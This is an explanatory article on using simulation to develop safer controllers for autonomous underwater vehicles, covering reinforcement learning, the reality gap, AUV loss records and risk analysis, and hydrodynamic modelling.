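# Sim-to-real transfer as a route to safer autonomous underwater vehicles

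## What are autonomous underwater vehicles, and what is sim-to-real transfer?

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is a robot that carries out a mission under water with no pilot and no cable to the surface. Scientists, navies and companies use AUVs to map the seabed, search for wrecks and mines, inspect pipelines and explore under ice. In sim-to-real transfer, engineers train or test the software that steers the robot in a computer simulation, then move it to the real machine. This can make development safer because the robot can make its early mistakes in simulation, without sinking, hitting a diver or getting lost under the ice. However, software that works in the simulation may not work in the sea.

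### AUVs, ROVs and the BlueROV2

Operators on a ship or on shore program an AUV to follow a route and take certain measurements. According to *What is an AUV?*, a page from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the vehicle stores its images and readings on board until a crew recovers it. Some AUVs hover, and others glide between the surface and the depths. NOAA lists weights from a few hundred pounds to several thousand, but research groups also build much smaller AUVs.

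A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) has a pilot, who sees live video. Cables link the vehicle to a ship and carry commands down and signals back, as NOAA's *What is the difference between an AUV and a ROV?* explains.

Much research on AUV control nevertheless uses an ROV. Blue Robotics sells the BlueROV2, which weighs 11–12 kg, from $4,900 and says thousands are in use. A pilot drives it with a laptop and a gamepad. Its software is open source, and its open frame has room for extra sensors and computers. Researchers can also start from a published model of the vehicle. *An Open-Source Benchmark Simulator* presents one that was checked by experiment and is intended for comparing control algorithms.

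To make this ROV stand in for an AUV, researchers mostly need to replace the pilot with a computer. Fernandez-Ayala, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Onboard Vision and MPC Navigation for Underwater Robots*, attached a second watertight tube to a BlueROV2, with a computer and a stereo camera inside, and ran all the perception and control software on board. They kept the outside connection for monitoring, recording data and sending the vehicle its position from motion-capture cameras in the test tank. In *A Navigation System for ROV's inspection on Fish Net Cage* (2025), by contrast, a host computer sends the motion commands to the vehicle, and the link lets people watch and control the inspection in real time. A team can also haul the robot back by its cable, which has a working strength of 35 kilograms-force, about three times the vehicle's weight in air.

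Researchers do not always distinguish AUVs from tethered vehicles. Chaffre, Wheare and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance*, call their BlueROV2 an AUV, yet their equations of motion include a term for the force of its cable. Such experiments are good evidence about control but weaker evidence about a vehicle operating alone at sea, with no crew connected by cable and usually no overhead camera to locate it.

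### Movement, sensing and communication

A body under water has six degrees of freedom. It can move forward and back (surge), sideways (sway), and up and down (heave), and it can rotate in roll, pitch and yaw (a change of heading). Small vehicles move by means of thrusters, which are electric motors with propellers, and can control only the movements their thrusters can produce. The standard BlueROV2 has four angled thrusters and two vertical ones; a version with eight gives full control of all six degrees of freedom. Builders often put floats on top and weights underneath so that the vehicle rights itself like a pendulum. This makes the vehicle less agile, as Cai, Chang and Girdhar (2024) point out in *Learning to Swim*, because it also resists deliberate turns.

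To control its movement, the vehicle needs to estimate its position and speed. A pressure sensor gives depth directly. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation. A Doppler velocity log (DVL) sends sound pulses to the seabed and calculates the vehicle's speed from the echoes' shift in frequency. Cameras show fine detail over a few metres of clear water, while sonar builds a coarser picture from echoes but also works in murky water. Software combines the readings, giving more weight to those with less uncertainty.

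None of these sensors gives a lasting fix of horizontal position on the open seabed. GPS can do this on land, but seawater blocks its radio signals, as DOSITS's *Underwater GPS* explains, so an AUV loses its satellite fix when it dives. It can continue by dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading over time, but the errors accumulate. A constant speed error of one centimetre per second becomes a position error of 36 metres after an hour.

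Most underwater positioning relies on sound, which travels much further than radio under water. Kaiser (2016), who managed the AUV programme at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, describes how a ship locates the AUV *Sentry* from up to six kilometres away. The ship sends out a signal, a device on *Sentry* replies after a fixed delay, and the ship computes direction and distance from the arrival of the reply. Sound moves through the ocean at roughly 1,500 metres per second, though Acoustics Today (2020) notes that the speed varies with temperature, salinity and depth. The signal and reply therefore take about eight seconds to travel six kilometres each way. Other systems use buoys or seabed stations, which a crew must install before the mission.

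The same physics limits communication with the vehicle. *Control of Marine Robots in the Era of Data-Driven Intelligence* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists low bandwidth, long delays and unreliable links among the basic problems of controlling groups of marine robots. An operator trying to reach a single vehicle faces the same problems. Nobody can steer an AUV away from an obstacle by joystick with an eight-second delay, so the onboard software has to avoid obstacles on its own.

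### How a conventional controller holds station

Suppose an AUV has to hover one metre from a steel pile of an offshore platform while its camera inspects a weld. Engineers call this station keeping, and they call the target position and heading the setpoint. A current is pushing the vehicle away from the setpoint.

The usual conventional controller for the job is a PID controller, which computes a corrective thrust from the error e, the distance between the setpoint and the vehicle:

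u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

The first term produces more thrust the further the vehicle has drifted. On its own, it would leave the vehicle slightly downstream, where the thrust equals the force of the current, because it produces no thrust without an error. The second term corrects this by summing the error over time, so it keeps growing until the thrust cancels the current and the error can fall to zero. Chaffre and colleagues rely on this property because their vehicle cannot measure the current. The third term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the motion so that the vehicle does not overshoot the setpoint.

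The three constants, or gains, suit one vehicle in one range of conditions. Adding a sensor housing increases the mass, changes the volume, and shifts the centre of buoyancy relative to the centre of mass. The BlueROV2's payload limit of 1.2 to 1.4 kg is more than a tenth of its weight. With the old gains, the heavier vehicle overshoots more, which matters when it is one metre from a pile. Changes in current also affect control. Drag rises roughly with the square of speed through the water, so the same extra thrust moves the vehicle differently in a strong current than in still water. When the current drops, the accumulated second term is too large, and the vehicle moves upstream of where it should be until that term shrinks. Engineers can choose cautious gains that are tolerable everywhere but make control sluggish, or they can retune by hand for each configuration. Cai and colleagues give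 the labour of retuning as a main reason for trying something else.

### Policies, rewards and reinforcement learning

Their alternative is a policy, a learned function that turns sensor readings into commands. It is a small neural network that takes in 17 numbers giving the vehicle's offset from the setpoint, its desired and current orientation, and its linear and rotational velocity. It outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, one for each thruster. The network learns how to map inputs to outputs through reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, rather than following rules written by an engineer.

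To train a vehicle to hold station, Cai and colleagues reward it at every time step for being close to the setpoint, pointing the right way, and using little thrust. The reward for position is exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the setpoint in metres. It is 1 at the setpoint, 0.78 at half a metre, 0.37 at one metre, and almost 0 at two metres. In training, the simulated vehicle starts at a random orientation up to two metres from the setpoint, and the policy controls it for three seconds. An algorithm then adjusts the policy network to make commands that led to more reward than expected more likely, and the cycle repeats until the reward stops rising.

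A policy can work with a conventional controller instead of replacing it. Chaffre and colleagues trained a policy to adjust the gains of a PID controller from moment to moment, within limits chosen to keep the control loop stable.

The first attempts in training are bad, and beside a real pile they would cause collisions. Training also takes many trials. Chaffre and colleagues ruled out training on the real vehicle because its battery would not last, so they trained in simulation.

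### The sim-to-real gap

A simulator is an approximation, and the sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the real world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that the phrase can blur. One is the mismatch between the simulated and real environments: the water, the motors, the sensors. The other, which they call the performance gap, concerns a particular policy π and is the difference in the total reward J it can expect in each:

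G = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

A crude simulator need not produce a large performance gap, since a robust policy may do equally well in simulation and in the sea. A small gap also doesn't show that a policy works well, because a policy that fails equally badly in both has a gap of zero.

Some failures come from training. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score well by exploiting errors in the simulator, and that transferring it can endanger the robot and people nearby. For instance, if simulated thrusters respond instantly, a policy can learn rapid reversals that cause oscillation on the real vehicle, whose motors respond with a delay.

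Zero-shot transfer means running a policy trained in simulation on the real vehicle with no further training or tuning. Cai and colleagues did this with CUREE, a small six-thruster AUV. In a tank, the vehicle used its camera, DVL and IMU to hold position above a printed marker while a person pushed it away with a stick. It returned each time, although nobody had measured how its current payload had changed its balance. It settled slightly off target, especially in pitch and sideways position, which Cai and colleagues attributed to the policy working well on average but being unable to adapt to the specific vehicle. The transfer also took some engineering, as they smoothed large jumps in the orientation error to compensate for delays missing from the simulator.

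Real measurements can also be used before training, to calibrate the simulator. In *FinsSim*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) estimated their vehicle's hydrodynamic parameters from pool measurements, a step known as system identification, and then trained a policy in the calibrated simulator. A pool trial counted as a success if the vehicle stayed within 10 cm of the setpoint on each axis and within 10 degrees of the target heading for ten continuous seconds. The policy from the calibrated simulator succeeded at seven of eight setpoints, while a PID controller and policies trained in a simplified simulator succeeded at none. The comparison between simulators is more informative than the one with the PID controller, whose typical heading error of 44 degrees looks more like the result of unsuitable gains than a limit of the method. Cai and colleagues found their policy only comparable to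 a hand-tuned PID controller.

Zhang and colleagues also relied on an overhead camera for good positioning. When they added random errors to the controller's input, typically 5 cm in position and 10 degrees in heading, successes fell to two of eight. An AUV far from any beacon may have to work with much larger errors.

### Training in simulation, testing in simulation

Simulation can make a controller's development safer by replacing the sea as the place for trial and error, so that collisions during training happen only to a simulated hull. Even a crude simulator provides this benefit, but avoiding accidents in training does not show that the finished policy is safe.

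Testing in simulation provides evidence about an existing controller, whether or not it was trained. Fernandez-Ayala and colleagues use a conventional controller and run the same estimation, planning and control programs in a simulated tank and a real one, so they can catch software faults before the vehicle enters the water. *LOTUSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for marine robots, describes a BlueROV2 controller built to tolerate motor faults. Its designers evaluated the controller in simulation, then confirmed in a pool that it adjusted the motor commands when faults occurred. Some tests combine a real vehicle with a simulated one. In *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025), a real BlueROV2 moved through a secured test site in step with an avatar in a 3D model of the site. The team left the use of real perception sensors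 to future work.

Simulated tests are only as reliable as the simulator's model of the conditions that matter. Training and testing a policy in the same simulator makes this worse, because a policy that learns to exploit a flaw in the simulator can pass the test by exploiting the same flaw.

A vehicle can also perform well without being safe, even at the single task of hovering beside a pile. Performance is how closely and how often the vehicle does the task, while safety depends on what happens to the vehicle, the structure and any people nearby, especially when the task goes wrong. A vehicle that succeeds in seven of eight trials gets the same score whether the eighth ends 15 cm off target or with the vehicle hitting the pile. Aljalbout and colleagues note more generally that policies with equal success rates can fail in very different ways, some of them critical. The reward formula for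 holding station doesn't include the pile, so a vehicle half a metre off target earns 0.78 whether it has moved towards the pile or away from it. Conversely, a vehicle that abandons the inspection and surfaces whenever its position estimate becomes doubtful would score badly at station keeping, but might well be safer.

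## Which costs and dangers of field trials can simulation remove?

The case for developing AUV controllers in simulation rests on four premises:

1. Trials at sea are expensive and can cost the vehicle.
2. Teaching a controller by trial and error, and testing it against rare events, takes more trials than the sea allows.
3. What a policy learns in simulation, or a test finds there, also holds in water.
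4. The risk that simulation removes is a large share of the total.

Whether simulated results hold in water is a question about simulators and transfer. The other premises concern AUVs at sea and can be partly tested against operators' records. The share of risk that simulation can remove gets the least attention, even though a perfect simulator would be of limited use if most vehicles were lost to leaks and bad connectors.

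### What losing a vehicle costs

The best-documented losses happened under Antarctic ice. The British vehicle Autosub2 was lost on 16 February 2005 beneath 250 metres of ice, some 15 km from the seaward edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf (Griffiths and Trembanis, *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*). A beacon gave the team its exact position, but they had no way to reach it (National Oceanography Centre, *The Story of Autosub*). *The ice pack may shut the door in our face* (Fazackerley, 2005) put the vehicle's value at £1.5 million, about a quarter of the £5.86 million that *Autosub under ice* (Griffiths, 2005) gives for the whole research programme.

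In early 2024 the University of Gothenburg lost Ran, a seven-metre AUV, in Antarctica. Ran was there on an expedition to Thwaites Glacier, but the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration reports that it disappeared under Dotson Ice Shelf on the last planned mission of the cruise. It did not surface at the meeting point, and the crew searched with acoustic instruments, a helicopter and drones but did not find it. The team's leader told the National Oceanography Centre (2024) that more than 40 earlier missions under ice had given the team confidence.

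Insurers pay only the residual value of a used vehicle, so the University of Gothenburg also needed a large donation to replace its lost AUV, Ran. The university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* gives winter 2026/27 as the delivery date, almost three years after the loss. Alfaro's *An Autonomous Submarine Disappeared in Antarctic Waters* puts Ran's price at about $3.7 million, but it gets the year of the loss wrong, so the figure is only a rough guide.

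Both vehicles were gathering scientific data when they disappeared, not testing a new controller. Their loss shows what a team would risk by experimenting under ice, but it is weak evidence of the danger of ordinary controller trials, which mostly take place in tanks, harbours and coastal water.

Griffiths and Trembanis collected loss figures by asking people in the industry. The manufacturer Hydroid said in 2007 that it knew of no losses among some 150 vehicles used in open water, on coasts and under sea ice, one of which had turned up intact after ten months. The developers of Seaglider, a vehicle that glides by changing its buoyancy, lost eight of their first ten and two of the next twelve, in places ranging from open water to sea ice. The two records are not directly comparable because the vehicles did different work, but the Seaglider figures suggest that losses are most likely early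 in the life of a new design.

Losing a vehicle temporarily also costs money. According to another part of the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*, a faulty navigation sensor once sent Autosub3, Autosub2's successor, in the wrong direction in the Celtic Sea. The vehicle hit the seabed and got tangled in a discarded fishing net, and the ship left it there because time was short. A second ship picked it up a few weeks later, and repairs kept it out of service for up to two months. The scientists could not complete the cruise they had planned around it.

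Every trial risks an accident during launch or recovery. Griffiths and Trembanis note that such accidents have destroyed vehicles often enough for some insurers to ask owners to share the risk. Simulation can reduce the number of launches that development needs, and with them the days of ship and crew time, but it cannot make each launch safer. It saves no launches or ship time on an expedition whose purpose is to collect data, because the vehicle has to go there anyway.

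### Estimating the risk of a mission: Autosub3

After Autosub2 was lost, the official inquiry recommended that engineers analyse reliability before any further campaign. Scientists wanted to send Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in early 2009, so they needed an estimate of the chance of losing it. An earlier estimate had relied on one expert, Griffiths, who worked closely with the vehicle's developers, and critics objected.

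In *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, Brito, Griffiths and Trembanis (2008) used the fault history of Autosub3, which had 63 faults and incidents over 28 missions of 1.5 to 302.5 km and none on ten more missions. Experts judged how likely each one was to lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. The same fault can have very different consequences in different environments, because a vehicle in trouble can surface and send its position in open water but not under an ice shelf.

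The 2008 report drew on ten experts, in separate groups with separate questionnaires. The journal version, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, uses the judgements of eight. To combine them, the 2008 team took a weighted average for each fault:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is expert i's probability and wᵢ is that expert's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The team also considered a logarithmic pool, which multiplies the judgements together, so a single answer of zero makes the combined probability zero however high the other experts' estimates are.

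The next step turned the judgements into a chance of survival over distance. The team adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. In its usual form, if n missions are still running at a certain distance and one ends in loss, the estimated chance of surviving beyond that point falls by a factor of 1 − 1/n. Autosub3 had suffered faults but no loss, so each fault counted as a fraction of a loss:

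S(r) = product of (1 − Pᵢ/nᵢ) over all faults that occurred before distance r

If 25 missions reached 20 km and one had a fault there with a P of 0.1, the survival estimate is multiplied by 0.996. Missions that ended without a fault stay in the count up to the distance they covered.

The last step was to estimate how much the team could lower the risk by running the vehicle for a set distance, before each mission, in water where a ship could recover it. This is the monitoring distance. If the vehicle gets through a monitoring distance m, its risk on a mission of length d is:

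P(loss) = 1 − S(m + d)/S(m)

Suppose a vehicle's chance of survival is 0.90 at 30 km, 0.85 at 60 km and 0.81 at 90 km. A 60 km mission straight from the ship then has a 15% risk of loss, while the same mission has a 10% risk if the vehicle first survives 30 km of monitoring. Monitoring reduces the risk only if faults tend to show up early.

| Missions planned under Pine Island Glacier | Sea ice in front of the glacier | Estimated probability of loss | Monitoring distance |
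|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set | None | 10% | 28 km |
| Minimum set | 30 km | 17% | 33 km |
| Desired set | None | 20% | 43 km |
| Desired set | 30 km | 23% | 48 km |

Autosub3's owner accepted the risk in all four cases. The estimates assume that engineers had fixed a motor fault from an earlier cruise and that the vehicle became more reliable with each successful mission.

Autosub3's return from Antarctica proves little, since a vehicle with a 23% risk of loss returns more than three times out of four. An Arctic campaign with a different vehicle provides a better check on risk estimates. In *A Behavioral probabilistic risk assessment framework for managing autonomous underwater vehicle deployments*, Brito, Griffiths and colleagues (2012) had experts agree on the risks at a workshop before the campaign and compare them with the outcome at a second workshop. Predicted and actual risk differed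 by at most 9%, which is encouraging, though the same experts judged both.

In the Autosub3 figures, much of the risk comes from where the vehicle goes and how far, which a better controller doesn't change. The main safeguard is a sea trial before every mission, meant to expose faults in that particular vehicle as its crew has just assembled it. Simulation can't find a fault such as a loose connector in the real vehicle.

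### How many trials does learning take?

*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), which describes a learned controller for a robotic fish, concludes that training has to happen in simulation because reinforcement learning needs millions of interactions. At ten commands per second, a common rate for a small vehicle, one million interactions take about 28 hours of continuous running.

Some tasks would need less time in the water than that. Chaffre and colleagues trained their policy over 5,000 episodes of up to 500 steps each, which they equate to about four hours of real vehicle use. The restarts would take longer. A simulator returns the vehicle to its starting point instantly, but in a tank someone has to drive it back. At half a minute each, 5,000 restarts would add 42 hours. A determined team could therefore train a simple policy in a tank, with some tedious weeks of work and a lot of battery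 charging, but doing it from a ship would be impractical.

Training in simulation has become very fast. Cai and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated vehicles in parallel on one graphics card and finished training in 10 to 20 minutes. Tunçay, Andres and Carlucho (2025), in *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles*, cut training time to under two minutes, and their policies followed trajectories and resisted disturbances in real water without further training. At that speed, an engineer can change the reward or the simulated vehicle's mass and retrain from scratch many times a day.

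The case for simulation is stronger for rare events. *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* (Pebody, 2008) describes how an ice keel, a ridge of ice projecting downwards, blocked Autosub2's path on 22 August 2004 as it returned from a 144 km mission under Arctic sea ice. The keel had drifted across the planned route. Testers can't arrange such an encounter in a field trial, and few owners would want them to. In a simulator, they can put a keel in the vehicle's way a thousand times, at different depths and drift speeds. This matters most for failures so rare that even a long run of successful missions would not reveal them.

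Simulation can also make trials in real water less dangerous. *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* reports BlueROV2 trials in a Marseille harbour where the obstacles existed only in a 3D model, so hitting one would not have caused a physical collision. The thrusters, water and acoustic positioning errors were real.

### Learning directly on the vehicle

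Instead of training in an imperfect simulator, a vehicle can learn in the water. *Adaptive low-level control of autonomous underwater vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Carlucho, De Paula and colleagues, 2018) is an early example that uses a deep neural network. Its policy used measurements of velocity and acceleration to control the six thrusters of Nessie VII, a research AUV at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh.

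Before moving to the water, the team ran the policy through 500 episodes of 70 seconds in a simulator, equivalent to almost ten hours of real operation. The simulations also revealed a problem that could have damaged the hardware. When the reward covered only accuracy, the policy reached the right speed with thruster commands too abrupt for a real vehicle. Penalising thruster use did not solve this, so the team added a penalty for sudden changes.

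The algorithm then continued to update the policy as the real vehicle moved in a tank. Nessie reached a forward speed of 0.4 metres per second in about 10 seconds and a sideways speed of 0.1 metres per second in about 16. Carlucho and colleagues credited starting in simulation with reducing cost and risk, and continuing in the tank with closing the gap between the simulator and the real robot. Seven years later, Carlucho co-authored the two-minute training method, which omits learning on the real vehicle.

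In *Self-Improving Autonomous Underwater Manipulation*, Liu, Ha and colleagues (2024) argue for real-world learning and dispute that trials are dangerous. They argue that letting a robot experiment on land is costly because of the safety precautions. Water cushions the robot, and their $1,600 one-piece drone is sturdy, so it could practise with few special safeguards.

The AquaBot system uses a camera-guided policy to grasp objects in a pool. It first learned by imitating 492 demonstrations from a human operator, then practised on its own, adjusting five numbers that scale its speed in different directions. After each attempt, a small neural network updated its prediction of how long a grasp would take with any set of these numbers, and the system tried either the best predicted set or a random one. After 120 attempts, it was 41% faster than the human operator and 68% faster than its initial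 policy.

The drone needed impressively few attempts, but practice tuned only five numbers, whereas Carlucho's policy network has 375,056 parameters. The demonstrations provided the hard part of the learning. The drone also had the help of a cable and of two cameras at the corners of the pool, which located it and allowed it to reset itself between attempts. None of this applies to a vehicle worth millions under an ice shelf. For a cheap robot in a pool, however, trials are neither hazardous nor very expensive, so the case for simulation there rests on speed and convenience.

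Some researchers instead use real data to learn how the vehicle moves. Palmer, Hatton and Hollinger (2026), in *Stochastic Physics-Informed Neural Networks on Lie Groups for Learning Underwater Vehicle Dynamics*, train a neural network to predict the vehicle's motion, including its uncertainty, within the constraints of physics. They tested the approach on a vehicle moving among the pylons of a harbour dock. A conventional model-based controller can use the network's predictions. Such a method still needs time in the water, but a pilot or an existing controller can collect the data, so training does not require crashes.

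### Which faults could a simulator have caught?

Training and testing in simulation address mistakes in control, so how much they reduce the danger to a working AUV depends on how much of that danger comes from such mistakes.

The inquiry into Autosub2 could not examine the vehicle, so its members estimated the likelihood of different failures. *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) puts the likelihood that the fault originated in manufacture or assembly at 52%, compared with 25% for maintenance, 14% for design, 7% for operations and 1% for external factors. It draws particular attention to electrical connectors and wiring.

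A simulator of the vehicle's motion cannot find a badly fitted connector. Simulation could have addressed at most the 22% attributed to design, operations and external factors, and probably much less, since many design errors concern seals or circuits. These figures are expert judgements about one loss, but they give little support to the view that bad control is the main threat.

A vehicle's response to a fault can also decide whether it survives. The inquiry thought it equally likely that Autosub2 had lost power or had received an abort command. In open water, aborting a mission and floating up is a sensible reaction to almost any problem, but under an ice shelf it traps the vehicle against the ice. A simulator that includes ice can show this before a mission, even if a faulty wire triggers the abort. The University of Gothenburg is buying Ran II with better decision support for emergencies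 and better navigation, which may reflect similar concerns, although nobody knows what happened to Ran.

Autosub6000, a deep-diving relative of the earlier Autosubs, has a longer record. Brito (2015), in *Risk and reliability analysis of Autosub 6000 autonomous underwater vehicle*, counted 110 faults in 68 missions between 2007 and 2012. Eight of the missions ended early. GPS and battery failures were the most frequent, and both came from design errors that the team later corrected. Missions below 3,000 metres were 92% more likely to abort than shallower ones.

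| Cause | Recorded example | What simulation could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly and maintenance | The likeliest origins of Autosub2's loss | Show how the vehicle reacts to losing power or a signal, but not find the fault |
| Hardware | Battery and GPS failures on Autosub6000 | Test the reaction to a failed part |
| Handling | Damage during launch and recovery | Reduce the number of launches |
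| Software | An abort under an ice shelf, one of two explanations for Autosub2 | Reveal the danger, if the simulated site has an ice ceiling |
| Sensing and control | Autosub3 following a faulty navigation sensor into the seabed | Reveal the danger, if testers simulate the faulty sensor |
| Environment | The ice keel in Autosub2's path in 2004 | Reveal the danger, if testers think of adding a keel |

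Software, the part of the vehicle that simulation tests most directly, accounts for a modest share of Autosub6000's unreliability. Brito estimates the vehicle's reliability at 0.7 for a 60 km mission, and that of its software alone at 0.95 over 20 hours. These periods are roughly comparable, since 60 km takes about 17 hours at one metre per second, so software would explain about 5 of the 30 percentage points of unreliability. The comparison is crude because the estimates come from different models and may not count the same events as failures.

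The evidence is also thin and getting old. *Reliability of two REMUS-100 AUVs based on fault log analysis* notes that few operators publish detailed fault histories of commercial AUVs. Its own covers 186 missions from 2003 to 2009, and the Autosub6000 log ends in 2012. Batteries and navigation have changed since then. Large research vehicles under ice may also fail for different reasons than small inspection vehicles in harbours.

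More importantly, all these vehicles had conventional controllers. Brito found that adding new technology to Autosub6000 roughly tripled its failure rate. A learned policy is new technology, and so is the onboard computer that runs it. A simulator can expose many of the faults a policy introduces, such as oscillation or odd behaviour in an unfamiliar current. Simulation is therefore more useful for a vehicle with a learned policy than it would have been for Autosub2. But some of the risk it removes from such a vehicle exists only because the team chose to replace a conventional controller with a learned one.

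## What does an underwater simulator calculate, and what does it leave out?

A simulator can train a policy, or expose a fault in one, only through the forces and sensor readings it calculates. It works in short steps, typically a few hundredths of a second long. At each step it adds up the forces on the vehicle, calculates the acceleration and moves the vehicle accordingly. It then generates the readings that the sensors would give in the new position, and the controller uses these to choose its next commands.

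### The equation of motion

Most underwater simulators use some version of an equation from the textbooks of Thor Fossen, a Norwegian specialist in the control of ships and underwater vehicles:

M ν̇ + C(ν) ν + D(ν) ν + g(η) = τ

Here ν lists the vehicle's six speeds, three linear and three rotational, and ν̇ is their rate of change. The vehicle's position and orientation are η, and τ is the forces and turning moments from the thrusters. The equation is Newton's second law with the forces of the water added. *Underwater Robotic Simulators Review for Autonomous System Development* (Aldhaheri, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates the terms that apply to any rigid body from those that exist only because the body is in water.

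M contains the vehicle's mass and its added mass. A vehicle that speeds up also has to speed up some of the water around it, so it responds as if it were heavier. Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, list a mass of 11.5 kg for the eight-thruster BlueROV2 Heavy, and an added mass of 5.5 kg for forward motion, 12.7 kg sideways and 14.57 kg vertically. A sideways push of 10 newtons (N) therefore accelerates it at 0.41 m/s². Without added mass, it would accelerate at 0.87 m/s².

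The Coriolis terms, C(ν)ν, are needed because the equation uses speeds along the vehicle's own axes, which turn with it. If a vehicle moving forwards swings its nose to the left, its momentum carries it on in the old direction, which is now partly sideways. Added mass also produces the Munk moment, which tends to turn a vehicle broadside to its path when it moves diagonally. The BlueROV2 Heavy figures give a turning moment of 0.72 newton metres (N m) when the vehicle moves forwards at 0.5 m/s and sideways at 0.2 m/s. In a simulated pipeline inspection by Chin and colleagues, including the Coriolis terms reduced one policy's error in its distance from the pipe by about 19%.

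D(ν)ν is damping, the resistance of the water. It comes mainly from friction along the hull and eddies behind it. Simulators usually model damping as the sum of two terms, one proportional to speed and one proportional to the square of speed. The squared term dominates as the vehicle goes faster.

The term g(η) covers weight and buoyancy. *CORL-AUV* (Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 25.9 kg vehicle that displaces almost exactly its own weight of water, so it neither sinks nor rises. A 1% error in its volume would add a steady upward or downward force of 2.5 N. Its centre of buoyancy is one centimetre above its centre of mass, which gives a righting moment of 0.44 N m when it tilts by 10 degrees. Because these forces and moments are so small, an extra sensor housing can upset a controller.

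Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MarineGym*, account for a current by subtracting its velocity from the vehicle's before they calculate the water's forces. A vehicle hovering beside a pile in a current of 0.3 m/s therefore has the same drag as one travelling at 0.3 m/s through still water. This method usually assumes that the current is the same over the whole vehicle. Fernandez-Ayala and colleagues also assume that it is constant and has no eddies.

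### Calculating the force of the water

Fossen's equation requires values for drag and added mass, which developers can get from fitted coefficients, the vehicle's surface shape, or a calculation of the flow around the vehicle.

Fitted coefficients need the least computation, only a few multiplications per step. Engineers can measure them by towing a model through a tank or by running trials with the real vehicle. Roche and colleagues drove their AUV up to speed, cut the thrusters and recorded how it slowed down, 60 times in straight lines and 30 times in rotation. *Optimal Excitation Trajectories for System Identification of Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes a model with 23 unknowns: six for mass and inertia, 16 for damping, and one for the difference between weight and buoyancy. In *Marinarium* (2026), Torroba, Dörner and colleagues point out that accurate values require controlled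 experiments and are hard to keep up to date as a vehicle's configuration changes.

Estimating a vehicle's hydrodynamic coefficients from standard formulas avoids experiments but can give very different values from a flow calculation. In *On the modification of the SPARUS II AUV* (2021), a flow calculation gave sideways and vertical drag coefficients up to 30% lower than the formulas did, and some coefficients for turning moments up to 80% lower.

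Even well-measured coefficients can be inaccurate at speeds outside the measured range. Suppose a vehicle's true drag is ½ρCAv², where the water density ρ is 1,000 kg/m³, the drag coefficient C is 1, the frontal area A is 0.15 m² and v is speed. If an engineer measures the drag at 0.3 m/s and assumes it is proportional to speed, the simulator will underestimate drag at higher speeds.

| Speed | True drag | Drag in the linear model |
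|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.75 N | 2.25 N |
| 0.3 m/s | 6.75 N | 6.75 N |
| 0.6 m/s | 27 N | 13.5 N |
| 1.0 m/s | 75 N | 22.5 N |

With 30 N of thrust, the simulated vehicle would reach 1.33 m/s and the real one only 0.63 m/s. A policy trained on the linear drag model would use far too little thrust at high speed and too much in a weak current. Roche and colleagues had the same problem when they fitted a linear model to their own trials, which mostly covered low speeds. Their model predicted drag better than a crude box-shaped approximation of the vehicle, but only up to about 0.43 m/s.

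A simulator can calculate forces from the vehicle's shape. *Stonefish* (Grimaldi, Cieślak and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that represents the hull as a mesh of triangles. It calculates the force on each triangle from the speed of the water relative to it, then adds up the forces, so the current can vary along the hull. When a vehicle's nose enters a current before its tail, the simulated vehicle turns, whereas a model with a single current for the whole vehicle would only push it sideways.

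The mesh method still relies on chosen coefficients. In Zhang and colleagues' version, one coefficient sets the pressure drag on triangles that face the flow, and another sets the friction on all triangles. The method also treats each triangle separately, without calculating how the hull changes the flow. In the simulation, a thruster sheltered behind the hull therefore gets the full force of the current.

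Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) calculates the flow by dividing the water around the vehicle into small cells and solving the equations of fluid motion across them. Roche and colleagues needed about 100 seconds for each combination of speeds, and two days on 48 processors for 10,000 combinations of the three linear speeds. Covering all six speeds just as densely would take 100 million combinations and decades of computing.

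They therefore calculated linear and rotational motion separately and trained two small neural networks to reproduce the results. The networks estimate drag 700,000 times faster than CFD, but they miss part of what happens when a vehicle moves and turns at once. Compared with CFD runs that included both kinds of motion, their average force error was 8.3 N, against 18.5 N for the box-shaped approximation. The CFD figures are also estimates, because they depend on a simplified turbulence model and a design drawing of the vehicle.

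| Method | Cost | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted coefficients | A few multiplications per step | Can match a particular vehicle closely | Unreliable outside the measured speeds and configuration |
| Surface mesh | A calculation for every triangle at every step | Handles currents that vary along the hull | Ignores how the hull changes the flow |
| CFD | About 100 seconds per combination of speeds in *CORL-AUV* | Includes the flow around the whole vehicle | Far too slow to run inside training |
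| Neural network trained on CFD | Days of CFD first, then very fast | Keeps much of the detail of CFD | Needs new CFD runs when the hull changes |

Speed is especially important for training. Roche and colleagues simulated 10,000 vehicles in parallel in steps of 0.02 seconds, which means 500,000 force calculations for each simulated second. If each calculation took 100 seconds and they ran one after another, one simulated second would take more than a year and a half to compute.

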